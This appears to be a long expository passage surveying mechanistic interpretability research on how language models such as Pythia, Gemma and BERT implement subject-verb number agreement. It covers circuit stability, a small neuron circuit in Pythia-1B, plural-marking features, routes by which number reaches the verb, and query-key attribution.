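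Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a simple network that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When one particular combination of inputs made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole combination, although the network processed that combination like any other. A transcoder trained on web text might similarly learn a feature for a common phrase. The graph would then show memorization where the model follows a general rule.

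Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, which records how much each output changes with each input. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

### Several circuits for the same behavior

More than one circuit may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several circuits reproduced the behavior without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

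Yavuz found similar redundancy in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One riddle had the answer "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and in one model four neurons were enough. Across three models, the full group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after looking at some of the results.

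Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models with a copying task, using words from different frequency ranges. The 75 circuits differed in structure but mostly worked on one another's words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

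*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports less reassuring results for GPT-2 Small. Mahale searched for the circuit behind a name-completion task using 15,840 combinations of published settings, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behavior matched barely more than chance would predict. The most common summary, from 41% of the circuits, placed the behavior in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. The circuits were still more consistent than random ones of the same size.

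Makou and colleagues kept the search method and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method, the measure of success and the circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. One method may keep finding versions of the same mechanism, while different methods may pick out different parts of the network. The study by Makou and colleagues is more relevant to agreement because they tested it directly, but they examined only connections between whole heads and MLPs, not features or word positions.

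### How much a circuit changes with the data

Circuits can also change when researchers redraw the example sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times for each of three tasks, including agreement, in GPT-2 Small and two Llama models. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

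The average was 0.56, which is about the score for two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 (14/26 = 0.54). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

A circuit search can give stable results across settings and still find circuits that don't reproduce the model's behavior. In one of the Llama models, agreement circuits changed less with the settings than circuits for the other tasks did, yet their predictions differed from the full model's on about three-quarters of the prompts.

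Mixing sentence types can add to the variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that GPT-2 Small's agreement circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, a circuit chosen to promote plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs when patched in another.

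Within a template, better scoring can reduce the variation. Integrated gradients gives equal weight to the slope at each step between two prompts. Wu and colleagues instead weight each slope by how much the activation changes in that step. The resulting circuits were at least as stable as those from integrated gradients, and often more stable. For image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.97 between repeated runs of a method designed to withstand small changes to the dataset.

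These resampling studies all concern circuits built from many prompts. An attribution graph for one prompt has no such sampling noise, because the same model, dictionary and settings give the same graph. But a different dictionary may give a different graph, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that retraining a transcoder changes most of its features. To check whether an agreement graph is stable, a researcher would therefore need to rebuild it with another dictionary and with other noun pairs, and report how often the same groups and connections reappear.

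## A small agreement circuit from subject to verb in Pythia-1B

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues described a circuit of only 18 MLP neurons and one attention head for number agreement in the fully trained Pythia-1B. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal that the noun is plural. The head copies the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight neurons there raise or lower the scores of the verb forms.

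Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit is made of the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, and it summarizes hundreds of sentences instead of one. Yao and colleagues used relevance patching to find candidate neurons, then tested them with ablations and swaps.

Attribution graphs and relevance patching share most of their mathematics. Both freeze the attention weights and the normalization denominators, and both stop the backward pass at the other MLPs. But an attribution graph replaces each MLP with a transcoder, while relevance patching keeps the neurons and freezes their GELU gates. Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their method would also work with neurons in place of transcoder features.

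Using neurons avoids error nodes because there is nothing to reconstruct. But Yao and colleagues didn't calculate a weight for every connection between their neurons, as one would for an attribution graph. Their evidence for how the parts connect comes from separate interventions.

### The sentences and the search area

"The key to the cabinet" is the paper's example, but the test sentences are about people, such as "The guard near the doctors". Yao and colleagues built them from 16 subject nouns, 16 nouns for the second position and six prepositions, and compared "is", "was" and "has" with "are", "were" and "have". They used 400 minimal pairs to find the circuit and another 192 to evaluate it. Both sets use the same subject nouns, so the main scores show how the circuit does on new combinations of familiar words. (It also works on many other words and sentence types.)

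Pythia-1B has 16 layers with eight heads each, numbered from zero. The head in the circuit is head 7 in layer 13. In most transformers, a layer's MLP can read the output of the attention heads in the same layer. Pythia models instead run a layer's heads and MLP in parallel (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*), so the first MLP that can read this head's output is in layer 14.

For this reason, the circuit's neurons come from the MLPs in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and in layers 14 and 15 at the prediction position. Yao and colleagues call these MLPs, together with the head, the scope of the circuit. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, so the scope contains 14 × 8,192 = 114,688 neurons, more than 6,000 times as many as the circuit.

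### How the circuit was built

Yao and colleagues built the circuit in four steps:

1. They ablated and swapped every head at the prediction position, and chose the one with the largest effect.
2. They scored the neurons with relevance patching, averaging over the 400 pairs.
3. They added a few neurons by hand. To find these, they had trained a direction for number at each layer and looked for neurons whose output moved along the next layer's direction when the subject changed from singular to plural.
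4. This gave 21 candidates. They removed the neuron whose loss made the least difference to necessity and sufficiency, tested the rest again, and repeated this until they had removed three.

The relevance score in the second step is

score = activation × gradient of the agreement gap

where the gradient comes from the altered backward pass. Using the activation itself, instead of the difference between two prompts, requires only one prompt. Both versions put the same 50 neurons at the top in the same order.

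Stopping the backward pass at other MLPs mattered more. This restriction gives a neuron no credit for its effects through later neurons, and removing it replaced 8 of the top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 with and without the restriction, and also under integrated gradients, so the neurons chosen by hand also ranked highly under the automatic methods. But 17 of the top 35 are not in the circuit, so different choices could have produced a different circuit of about the same size.

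Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they made several judgment calls and that the circuit may not be the smallest or best-performing one. They wanted a readable account of one route through the model and don't offer the procedure as a general method.

### From the plural noun to the verb

The circuit contains these neurons:

| Position | Neurons | Layers | Active for | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
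| Subject | 10 | 1, 5, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | Plural nouns | Strengthen the plural signal |
| Prediction | 1 | 14 | Plural subjects | Promotes plural verbs |
| Prediction | 2 | 14 | Singular subjects | Promote singular verbs |
| Prediction | 4 | 14, 15, 15, 15 | Plural subjects | Oppose plural verbs |
| Prediction | 1 | 15 | Singular subjects | Opposes singular verbs |

To find out what the ten subject neurons respond to, Yao and colleagues placed 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns after "The", along with 144 words that are not nouns. The neurons' average activations were between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns, about −0.1 on singular nouns, and between −0.1 and 0 on other words. GELU can't produce values below about −0.17, so these neurons are effectively off unless the word is a plural noun. Six of the ten distinguish plural from singular nouns better than any other neuron in their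 layer.

These neurons therefore detect plurals and don't distinguish a singular noun from a word like "quickly". Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-70M, where changing plural features affected the verb more than changing singular ones. After "The key", the model may treat the subject as singular because there is no plural signal.

Head 7 in layer 13 then carries the signal to "cabinet". Yao and colleagues swapped only what the head copied from one position at a time to see where it gets the number information. The link from the subject scored 0.38 and the link from the preposition 0.18, while the links from the second "the" and the second noun scored no more than 0.02. So in "The keys to the cabinet", some of the plural information would reach the head through "to", and another part of the model must have moved it there from "keys".

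Between them, the neurons in layers 14 and 15 respond to both singular and plural subjects at "cabinet". The neuron that promotes plural verbs averages an activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. The stronger of the two neurons that promote singular verbs averages 1.67 after singular subjects and −0.05 after plural ones. This neuron may not depend on a singular signal, because it would behave the same way if it were on by default at this position and the plural signal turned it off.

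*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found a single neuron in Gemma 2B that promotes both singular and plural verbs. Its value was positive after plural subjects, which promoted plural verbs, and negative after singular subjects, which promoted singular verbs. This is possible because neurons in Gemma's MLPs can have large negative values. Pythia's can't, so it needs separate neurons for singular and plural.

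Five of the eight neurons at the prediction position work against agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", four of them would activate and push the model away from "are". Removing any one of the five increases the agreement gap by 3% to 7%, and removing all five increases it by 25%, from 3.48 to about 4.3. That would raise the odds of the right verb from about 32:1 to about 77:1. Perhaps these neurons keep the model from becoming too confident, but the experiments don't test this. Yao and colleagues kept the strong ones during pruning because they wanted the circuit to reflect what the model does, not only the parts that help.

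### How much of the agreement gap the circuit accounts for

On the 192 evaluation pairs, the model's normal agreement gap is 3.48. When Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of all the circuit's parts with their averages, it fell to 0.76, or odds of about 2 to 1 for the right verb:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

When they used the activations from the other sentence of each pair instead, the gap fell to −2.29. The model now preferred the wrong verb by about 10 to 1. The other sentence's own gap, with the verbs in the same order, is −3.48, so

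sufficiency = (3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

They ran the same tests on the head alone and on everything in the scope:

| Parts changed | Gap after ablation | Necessity | Gap after swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| Circuit (head and 18 neurons) | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| Full scope (head and all 114,688 neurons) | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

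The circuit has about 94% of the effect of the full scope on both measures. But this comparison overstates the contribution of the 18 neurons, because the head accounts for most of the effect in both cases. Adding all the neurons in the scope to the head lowers the gap after ablation by another 0.57, while adding only the 18 lowers it by 0.39, or 68% as much. The figure for swaps is 75%, and both shares are still impressive for so few neurons.

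The scores also don't show that the parts work as a chain. The swap sets the head's output directly to its value from the other sentence, so the head would carry the same signal even if the ten subject neurons didn't influence it. In this test, those neurons can add to the score only through other routes, such as a weaker head in layer 15.

The routing test, which swaps a neuron while blocking its path through a particular head, gives better evidence for the chain. Yao and colleagues applied it to the 32 top-ranked neurons at each of three positions. In the fully trained model, most of the subject neurons acted mainly through head 7 in layer 13, and most of the neurons at the prediction position responded mainly to that head.

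The ten subject neurons probably supply less than half of the number signal. When Yao and colleagues tested subject neurons without the head, they needed roughly the top 31 to reach 50% on both measures. The head can also read number information that the embedding and the first MLP have already written at "keys".

Another test left the circuit unchanged and replaced the values of all the other neurons in the scope with their values from random sentences. The average gap was 3.68 when the random sentence's subject had the same number as the original subject and 3.54 when it had the opposite number. This difference of 0.14 is much smaller than the shift of 5.77 from swapping the circuit, so the other neurons in the scope add little as long as the circuit is intact.

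### A single direction in the head's output

At the prediction position, the head outputs 256 numbers, which the matrix W_O then turns into a vector for the residual stream. Yao and colleagues found that almost all of the output's effect on agreement comes from a single direction in this 256-dimensional space.

They found the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), the method they had also used to choose some of the neurons. DAS trains a unit vector v so that swapping only the part of the output along v changes the model's answer to that of the other sentence:

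new output = x + (x′ · v − x · v) v

Here x is the head's output on the current sentence and x′ is its output on the other sentence. The part of x at right angles to v doesn't change.

| Part of the head's output | Gap after ablation | Necessity | Gap after swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| The trained direction | 1.01 | 71% | −1.50 | 71% |
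| The other 255 dimensions | 3.64 | −4.5% | 3.71 | −3.3% |

The trained direction scores higher than the whole output that contains it because the rest of the output has a small opposite effect, as the last row shows. Swapping the direction moves the gap by 4.98 toward the wrong verb, while swapping the other 255 dimensions moves it by 0.23 the other way. The net effect is 4.75, almost the same as the 4.73 from swapping the whole output.

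Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this holds in general for small changes. Let Δ be the change in the head's output between the two sentences and w the gradient of the gap. Then

effect of whole output ≈ w · Δ = (w · v)(v · Δ) + effect of the rest

Changing the direction alone has a larger effect than changing the whole output exactly when the rest of the output has the opposite effect. Training can cause this, because DAS usually uses a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect and so favors directions that leave out whatever opposes it. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a direction trained this way had three times the effect of changing the entire input. When they trained toward the model's natural effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

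In Pythia-1B, the direction's effect is only about 5% larger than the whole head's. This supports the claim that one direction can account for nearly all of the head's effect, but the difference is too small to show that the direction represents number more cleanly than the head does.

A different problem is harder to rule out. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a swap along one direction can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a head's output has three numbers:

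- The first differs between singular and plural subjects, but later layers ignore it.
- The second can change the verb, but is always zero in ordinary runs.
- The third differs between singular and plural subjects and determines the verb.

Swapping along a direction that mixes the first two numbers can change the verb, because the difference in the first number moves the output along that direction, which also changes the second number. If the second number has twice as much influence on the verb as the third, the swap has the same effect as changing the third. Swapping everything except this direction has no effect, because the changes in the second and third numbers cancel. So the weak effect of the other 255 dimensions in Pythia-1B doesn't prove that the model normally uses the trained direction.

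The paper suggests two checks. One is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and repeat the swap. The other is to measure how much the remaining part varies between ordinary prompts.

The result from Gemma 2B makes it more plausible that Pythia has a real direction for grammatical number. Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied head 7 in layer 13, which coincidentally has the same label as the Pythia head. They found the direction along which the head's output varied most across sentences, rather than training one to change the verb, and it separated singular from plural subjects. Moving the head's output along this direction could reverse the model's choice of verb form. The Gemma direction clearly varies in ordinary runs, but the same check would still be useful in Pythia.

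### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit starts after the model has encoded "keys" as plural. Yao and colleagues left out the layer 0 MLP, which may construct the number signal, because ablating it does so much damage.

The circuit also omits other routes. Head 2 in layer 15 scores 14% on the lower of its two measures, and head 6 in layer 7 scores 6%. Some neurons at the preposition also matter, the strongest with a relevance score of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the strongest at the subject and 0.69 at the prediction position. The circuit's scores still reflect some information from the preposition, because the swap replaces the head's whole output, including what the head read from that position. A much larger circuit, with 1,024 neurons and the main attention heads, reached 98% necessity and 99% sufficiency but would be far harder to understand.

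The circuit doesn't explain why the head copies number from "keys" and not from "cabinet". Relevance patching freezes the attention weights, and a swap replaces the head's finished output, so neither shows what determines where the head attends. The test of separate links doesn't help either, because the second noun is the same in both sentences of a pair.

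## Plural marking, routes and agreement errors in feature-level circuits

The Pythia-1B circuit consists of neurons, but other studies trace agreement through dictionary features, which researchers can label with phrases like "plural nouns" or "promotes singular verbs". The labels make it clearer what each step represents, although the most detailed results come from Pythia-70M, which has only six layers.

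### The Gemma-2 2B graph

Hanna and colleagues published a graph for Gemma-2 2B that uses a prompt very similar to the running example, "The keys on the cabinet". If their feature for the ends of plural subjects is active at "cabinet", it combines two facts the model needs there, that the subject is plural and that a verb could come next.

They report no interventions on this graph, so its supernodes and edges remain hypotheses. They did test graphs for two other prompts. In one, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features, found on a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

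The equivalent test for agreement would turn down the plural features and add singular ones from "The key on the cabinet". This may be difficult because there may be few singular features to add.

Even a well-tested graph would cover only one sentence. In the joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues compare such graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Finding a general mechanism for agreement requires studying many sentences.

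### Circuits for four kinds of sentence

Marks and colleagues built circuits for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B from many minimal pairs at once. They used four kinds of sentence:

| Sentence type | Example | The next verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | parents |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | managers |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | athlete |
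| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | secretaries |

"The keys to the cabinet" belongs to the last type. For each type, they estimated the effect of every autoencoder feature and error term at each position, averaged the estimates over the pairs, and kept those above a threshold. The autoencoders cover the attention outputs as well as the MLPs and the residual stream, so these circuits, unlike standard attribution graphs, include features for what the heads have copied.

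They then replaced everything outside the circuit with averages and measured

faithfulness = (gap with circuit only − gap with everything averaged) / (normal gap − gap with everything averaged)

About 100 nodes were enough for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2 2B. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 to reach half. (The much smaller neuron circuits from Arora and colleagues have since made that comparison out of date.)

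The test was lenient in two ways. It left out the first third of each circuit, because the early parts deal with particular words and the test sentences used different ones. It also kept the circuits' error terms, and removing those in the residual stream sharply reduced performance.

### From noun features to verb features

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get circuits small enough to label by hand. For agreement across a relative clause, this left 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2 2B, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. If the normal gap were 3 and the fully averaged model had no preference, such a circuit would keep a gap of 0.63, and the odds of the right verb would be about 2 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The diagrams therefore show some of the strongest parts of the mechanism but don't account for most of the effect.

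The Pythia circuit has three groups of nodes. The labels below come from Marks and colleagues' conference slides.

| Position in "The girls that the teacher sees" | Features | Error nodes | Typical labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("girls") | 48 | 8 | "plural nouns", "animate plural nouns" |
| Next word ("that") | 5 | 4 | "relative pronouns", "tokens after plural nouns" |
| Last word ("sees") | 16 | 5 | "promotes plural verb forms", "promotes singular verbs" |

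The earliest features at the subject respond to individual words like "mother". Later ones respond to plural nouns in general, and one near the end of the network responds to plural subjects. At the last word, the labels switch from describing nouns to describing the verb forms that the features promote, which is the step from noun number to verb number.

Marks and colleagues describe two pathways between these groups. In one, features that detect the subject's number promote matching verb forms wherever they are active. In the other, features that detect the start and end of the clause help move the subject's number to the clause's last word.

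Gemma-2 2B also has features that track the number of a noun phrase's main noun and stay active until the phrase ends, but according to the paper's appendix, they turn off on an inner phrase with the opposite number. In "The keys to the cabinet", they would therefore turn off on "the cabinet", where the model has to predict a verb that agrees with "keys".

In both models, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features. They overlap less with the circuits for the other two sentence types, in which the subject is the last word and information about its number doesn't have to move to a later position.

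The labels also suggest a difference between nouns and verbs. At the subject, nearly all the number labels on the slides are plural, whereas at the last word each verb form has several features.

### Measuring 367 verbs instead of one

Solinsky and Pakhomov examined this difference in Pythia-70M in November 2026. They trained autoencoders on what each attention layer and MLP adds to the residual stream, so that every feature has a definite source. They also trained autoencoders on the embedding and unembedding matrices.

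The autoencoders explained 80% to 90% of the variance in almost every part of the model. Autoencoders for an untrained copy of the model did about as well, so this is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, and stronger evidence has to come from interventions.

For these, they used three of the sentence types from Marks and colleagues, leaving out the simple one, and added 200 pairs with longer relative clauses, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for".

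Most studies compare "is" with "are", or a few such pairs. A feature can change that comparison for reasons unrelated to number, for example because it signals a form like "is walking". Solinsky and Pakhomov instead used 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens and which rarely occur as nouns. For each verb, they took the log of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's, and gave it the weight

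weight = −1 / log(p(singular form) + p(plural form))

A verb whose two forms have a total probability of 10% gets a weight of 0.43, and one with a total of 0.01% gets 0.11. Improbable verbs count for less because the model handles them badly. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", it gives "shoots" a higher probability than "shoot", although both are below 0.01%. The score also penalizes interventions that make verbs more or less likely overall instead of changing which form is more probable.

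They selected candidate features whose values on singular and plural prompts barely overlapped. They then swapped each feature's value across the minimal pair, in both directions, and used the verb score to calculate its sufficiency, which they call its strength. They kept features with a strength above 20% in at least one direction.

The same measure works for a connection between two features, with the later feature's value in place of the verb score. In sentences with a relative clause, for example, setting a plural-noun feature from the first MLP to its singular value at a plural subject moved a plural-verb feature at the last word 75% of the way to its own singular value. Repeating the swap while holding the features in between at their original values tested whether such a connection was direct.

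### Plural as the marked value

Almost all the noun features that passed these tests had high values for plural nouns and low values for singular ones. Only the long relative clauses produced noun features with high values for singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia-70M marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Linguists call this a privative system, as opposed to a binary one, which has a separate mark for each value. English spelling works the same way for most nouns, since the plural "keys" adds an ending to "key".

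The swaps were also lopsided. These are the results for the strongest feature in the embeddings:

| Sentence type | Plural feature removed from a plural subject | Plural feature added to a singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Across a relative clause | 64% | 21% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 63% | 26% |
| Within a relative clause | 74% | 19% |

Removing the plural feature moves the model most of the way to the singular verb, while adding it to a singular noun moves the model only about a fifth or a quarter of the way to the plural verb.

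This difference doesn't by itself show that the singular is the default. Eight embedding features matter for agreement across a relative clause. The effects of removing them one at a time add up to 360%, and the effects of adding them one at a time add up to 79%, though overlap between the features probably inflates both totals. We would expect this difference if later layers need several plural features together, because removing any one would then break the signal, while adding only one would not be enough. A model that also marked the singular could show the same pattern.

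The scarcity of singular noun features is better evidence. The plural-detecting neurons in Pythia-1B also support the conclusion, and this evidence doesn't depend on a dictionary. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found mostly plural features in the embeddings of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

Pythia-70M has several embedding features for plural nouns. One is strongest for people and organizations ("employees", "governments"), another for objects ("lamps", "locks", "boxes"), and a third for words about art, learning and religion ("songs", "scholars", "churches"). "Keys" would probably depend mostly on the object feature. Most of the test sentences in these studies are about people, so the studies may overstate the first feature's importance.

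Other distinctions between features may not be real. Two plural features in the first MLP had almost identical effects on everything after them, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split one feature into two.

### Singular verbs by default

Singular is also the default for verbs. In every set of sentences, the most important effect of a plural subject was to suppress a feature that favors singular verbs. This feature is a direction in the unembedding matrix shared by the vectors for words like "is", "has", "says" and "delivers". (One passage of the paper describes it as a feature for plural nouns, but the words the paper lists for it are singular verbs.) Plural subjects also promoted a feature for plural verbs like "are" and "have", but this mattered less than suppressing the singular one.

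If suppression only cancelled the singular preference, the model would have no preference between singular and plural verbs. The extra push toward "are" could come from the features that promote plural verbs, or from the suppressed direction itself if its value falls below zero, which would make singular verbs less likely.

What activates the singular feature is unknown. Finding out would require comparing prompts where a verb can come next with prompts where one can't, and Solinsky and Pakhomov left that comparison for later work.

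If Gemma-2 2B has a default of this kind, the published graph might not show it, because the prompt is plural and the graph includes only active features.

### Three routes from subject to verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov found three routes by which number reaches the word where the model predicts the verb:

| Route | Example | Path of the number information |
|---|---|---|
| No hop | The man that the dog | Stays at "dog" |
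| One hop | The keys to the cabinet | "keys" → "cabinet" |
| Two hops | The keys to the cabinet | "keys" → "to" → "cabinet" |

The first route works when the subject is the last word. The MLPs can then turn the noun's number into a preference for a verb form at the same position, so no attention head has to move the number information.

On the second route, an attention head copies grammatical number from the subject straight to the last word. In sentences with a relative clause, one head in the final layer carried 56% of the effect of the main plural-noun feature on the main plural-verb feature. No MLP receives the output of a head in Pythia's final layer, so this head has to favor a verb form directly, unlike the main head in Pythia-1B.

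The third route goes through the word after the subject. At "to", one feature is high when the subject is singular and another is high when it is plural. They compete to control a plural-verb feature at the last word, which the paper labels 4:attn:429. Part of this route works like a double negative:

1. A singular subject activates the singular feature at "to".
2. That feature holds down the plural-verb feature at "cabinet".
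3. A plural subject weakens the singular feature, which releases the plural-verb feature.

The network has no separate feature for the singular on the noun itself, but it has one on the next word.

No route had more than two hops. Even in the 11-token sentences, all the important features were at the subject, the word after it, or the last word.

Other studies found some evidence of the same routes. The main head in Pythia-1B reads number from both the subject and the preposition. Marks and colleagues found features at "that" for words that follow plural nouns. The routes would also explain why their circuits overlapped in pairs. Agreement across a phrase and agreement across a clause both need the second and third routes, while simple agreement and agreement within a clause need only the first.

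The circuits are still incomplete. Some features affected the verb but had no strong connection to any other feature in the circuit. For about 54% of the connections in the relative-clause sentences, a single feature inside one head carried more than half of the effect, but Solinsky and Pakhomov had too many such connections to summarize. Their autoencoders for queries and keys were not useful, so the circuits don't show why a head attends to the subject.

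### How a plural signal reaches the wrong verb

The two-hop route also causes errors. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", as in "The lawyers that the minister likes". The no-hop route favors a singular verb, but the plural signal from "lawyers" also arrives through "that" and favors a plural one.

The plural signal reaches the relative clause because the model also sends it to positions before the main verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the plural-verb feature at each position in the longer sentences and found that, when the main subject was plural, it was active on every word of the relative clause. One plausible reason is that the model predicts a next word at every position and can't determine in advance where the clause will end. The signal helps the model predict the main verb but interferes when the clause needs a singular verb of its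 own.

Removing the feature from the last word of prompts like "The boys that the mother" increased the preference for a singular verb and eliminated much of the interference. Removing any feature that promotes plural verbs should increase that preference, so this result alone is weak evidence. The explanation is convincing because the feature's normal value also depends on the main subject's number. The model still needs the feature to help choose the main verb after the clause.

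The opposite mismatch, as in "The lawyer that the ministers", interferes less with agreement. The two-hop route can also promote singular verbs, but more weakly. Solinsky and Pakhomov connect this to psycholinguistic research in which the plural is the marked number for people too.

### When the attractor is the last word

The interfering noun comes before the subject in the sentences about lawyers, but in "The key to the cabinets" it comes after the subject, at the position where the model predicts the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov didn't test how such a noun interferes, but the routes they describe suggest how it might. The no-hop route takes number from whatever noun is at the last position. At "cabinets" it would pick up plural features and suppress the singular verb, as if "cabinets" were the subject. The one-hop and two-hop routes would have to outweigh it for the model to predict the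 singular verb.

If this is right, a plural attractor after a singular subject should disrupt agreement more than a singular attractor after a plural subject, because "cabinets" adds an active plural signal and "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" does not. Von der Malsburg and Padó measured an effect of plural attractors that fits this, but they looked at the models' output, not the cause. A direct test would replace the values of the plural features at "cabinets" with their values at "cabinet", leave the subject unchanged, and measure how much of the attraction disappeared.

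The circuits from Yao and colleagues and from Marks and colleagues can't settle the question, because their input pairs differ only in the subject, and tracing an attraction error would require pairs that differ in the attractor.

### Sentence structure and errors in BERT

Another possibility is that some errors happen because the model connects the subject and verb at the wrong stage. *Derivational Probing* (2025) looked for this in two sizes of BERT, with 12 and 24 layers. It used a probe that tries to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from the distances between word vectors. The probe's accuracy at each layer then gives an average layer at which part of the tree appears:

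expected layer = sum of (layer × gain in accuracy at that layer) / total gain

For example, if accuracy rises by 0.4 at layer 3 and by 0.2 at layer 7, the expected layer is (3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 4.3.

In both models, the structure inside phrases like "the senators behind the architect" tended to appear first, followed by the links between the main verb and the words that depend directly on it. The study then compared grammatical sentences with versions in which the verb had the wrong number. The smaller model preferred the grammatical version in 984 of 1,000 cases and the larger one in 983. When the models failed, the links to the main verb appeared earlier than in successful cases for the smaller model and later for the larger one. In one of the larger model's successes, the subject and verb became linked around layer 5, compared with around layer 12 in one of its failures. The study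 suggests there is a best time to link them.

This evidence is correlational, since the study didn't alter the point at which the structure formed to see whether the errors went away. It also rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models show opposite patterns. The two failures it illustrates, "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" and a similar sentence about senators, can't be attraction errors, because both nouns in each sentence are plural and neither could have pulled the verb toward the singular.

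BERT also reads the whole sentence, including the verb's object, before it scores the verb. In GPT-2, which reads from left to right like Pythia and Gemma, both kinds of structure appeared at about the same layers. The study didn't compare GPT-2's agreement errors with its successes.

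## Why attention heads look at the subject

An attribution graph for "The keys to the cabinet" can show that a plural signal moved from "keys" to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb, but not why the attention head copied from "keys" rather than from "cabinet". The attention weights are frozen, so a weight of 0.8 on "keys" is a constant in the calculation.

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns constant, which hides most of the grammar behind agreement. When two nouns precede the verb, a head could copy the number of either, so the verb form depends on which noun the head attends to. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) treats the link between subject and verb as the critical one for this reason. A model that represents this link at least encodes which noun determines the verb form. The paper also reports that probing for syntax fails to explain how well models do on agreement tests,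 so finding the subject with a probe doesn't show what the head responds to.

### A correct graph that misses the explanation

One test prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and breaks off in the next sentence after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". In the first paper on attribution graphs, the graph had a strong edge to the output from the "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that this edge is accurate but not useful. The model did copy the earlier "Sally", but the graph would look the same if it always copied the most recent name. The graph doesn't show that "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time and that the current word is "Aunt" again. Researchers call this kind of copying induction.

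An agreement graph also doesn't show why the head attends to "keys". The edge from "keys" would be the same whether the head attends to that word because it is the subject, the first noun, or the word after the first "The". Distinguishing these explanations requires other prompts, such as "Near the keys, the cabinet", where the subject is the second noun.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

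Kamath and colleagues fill the gap with query-key attribution. Before softmax turns a head's scores into weights, each score is a product of two vectors, and the method breaks that product into parts:

1. Take the score that a head at "cabinet" gives to some position. Apart from a fixed scaling, it is

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

where x is the residual stream at "cabinet", y is the residual stream at the other position, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys.

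2. Use a sparse autoencoder to write both vectors as sums of features:

x = sum of a_i f_i + bias + error

y = sum of b_j g_j + bias + error

Here a_i and b_j are activations, and f_i and g_j are the features' vectors.

3. Multiply out the product:

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of a_i b_j (W_Q f_i) · (W_K g_j) + terms with a bias or an error

4. Sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

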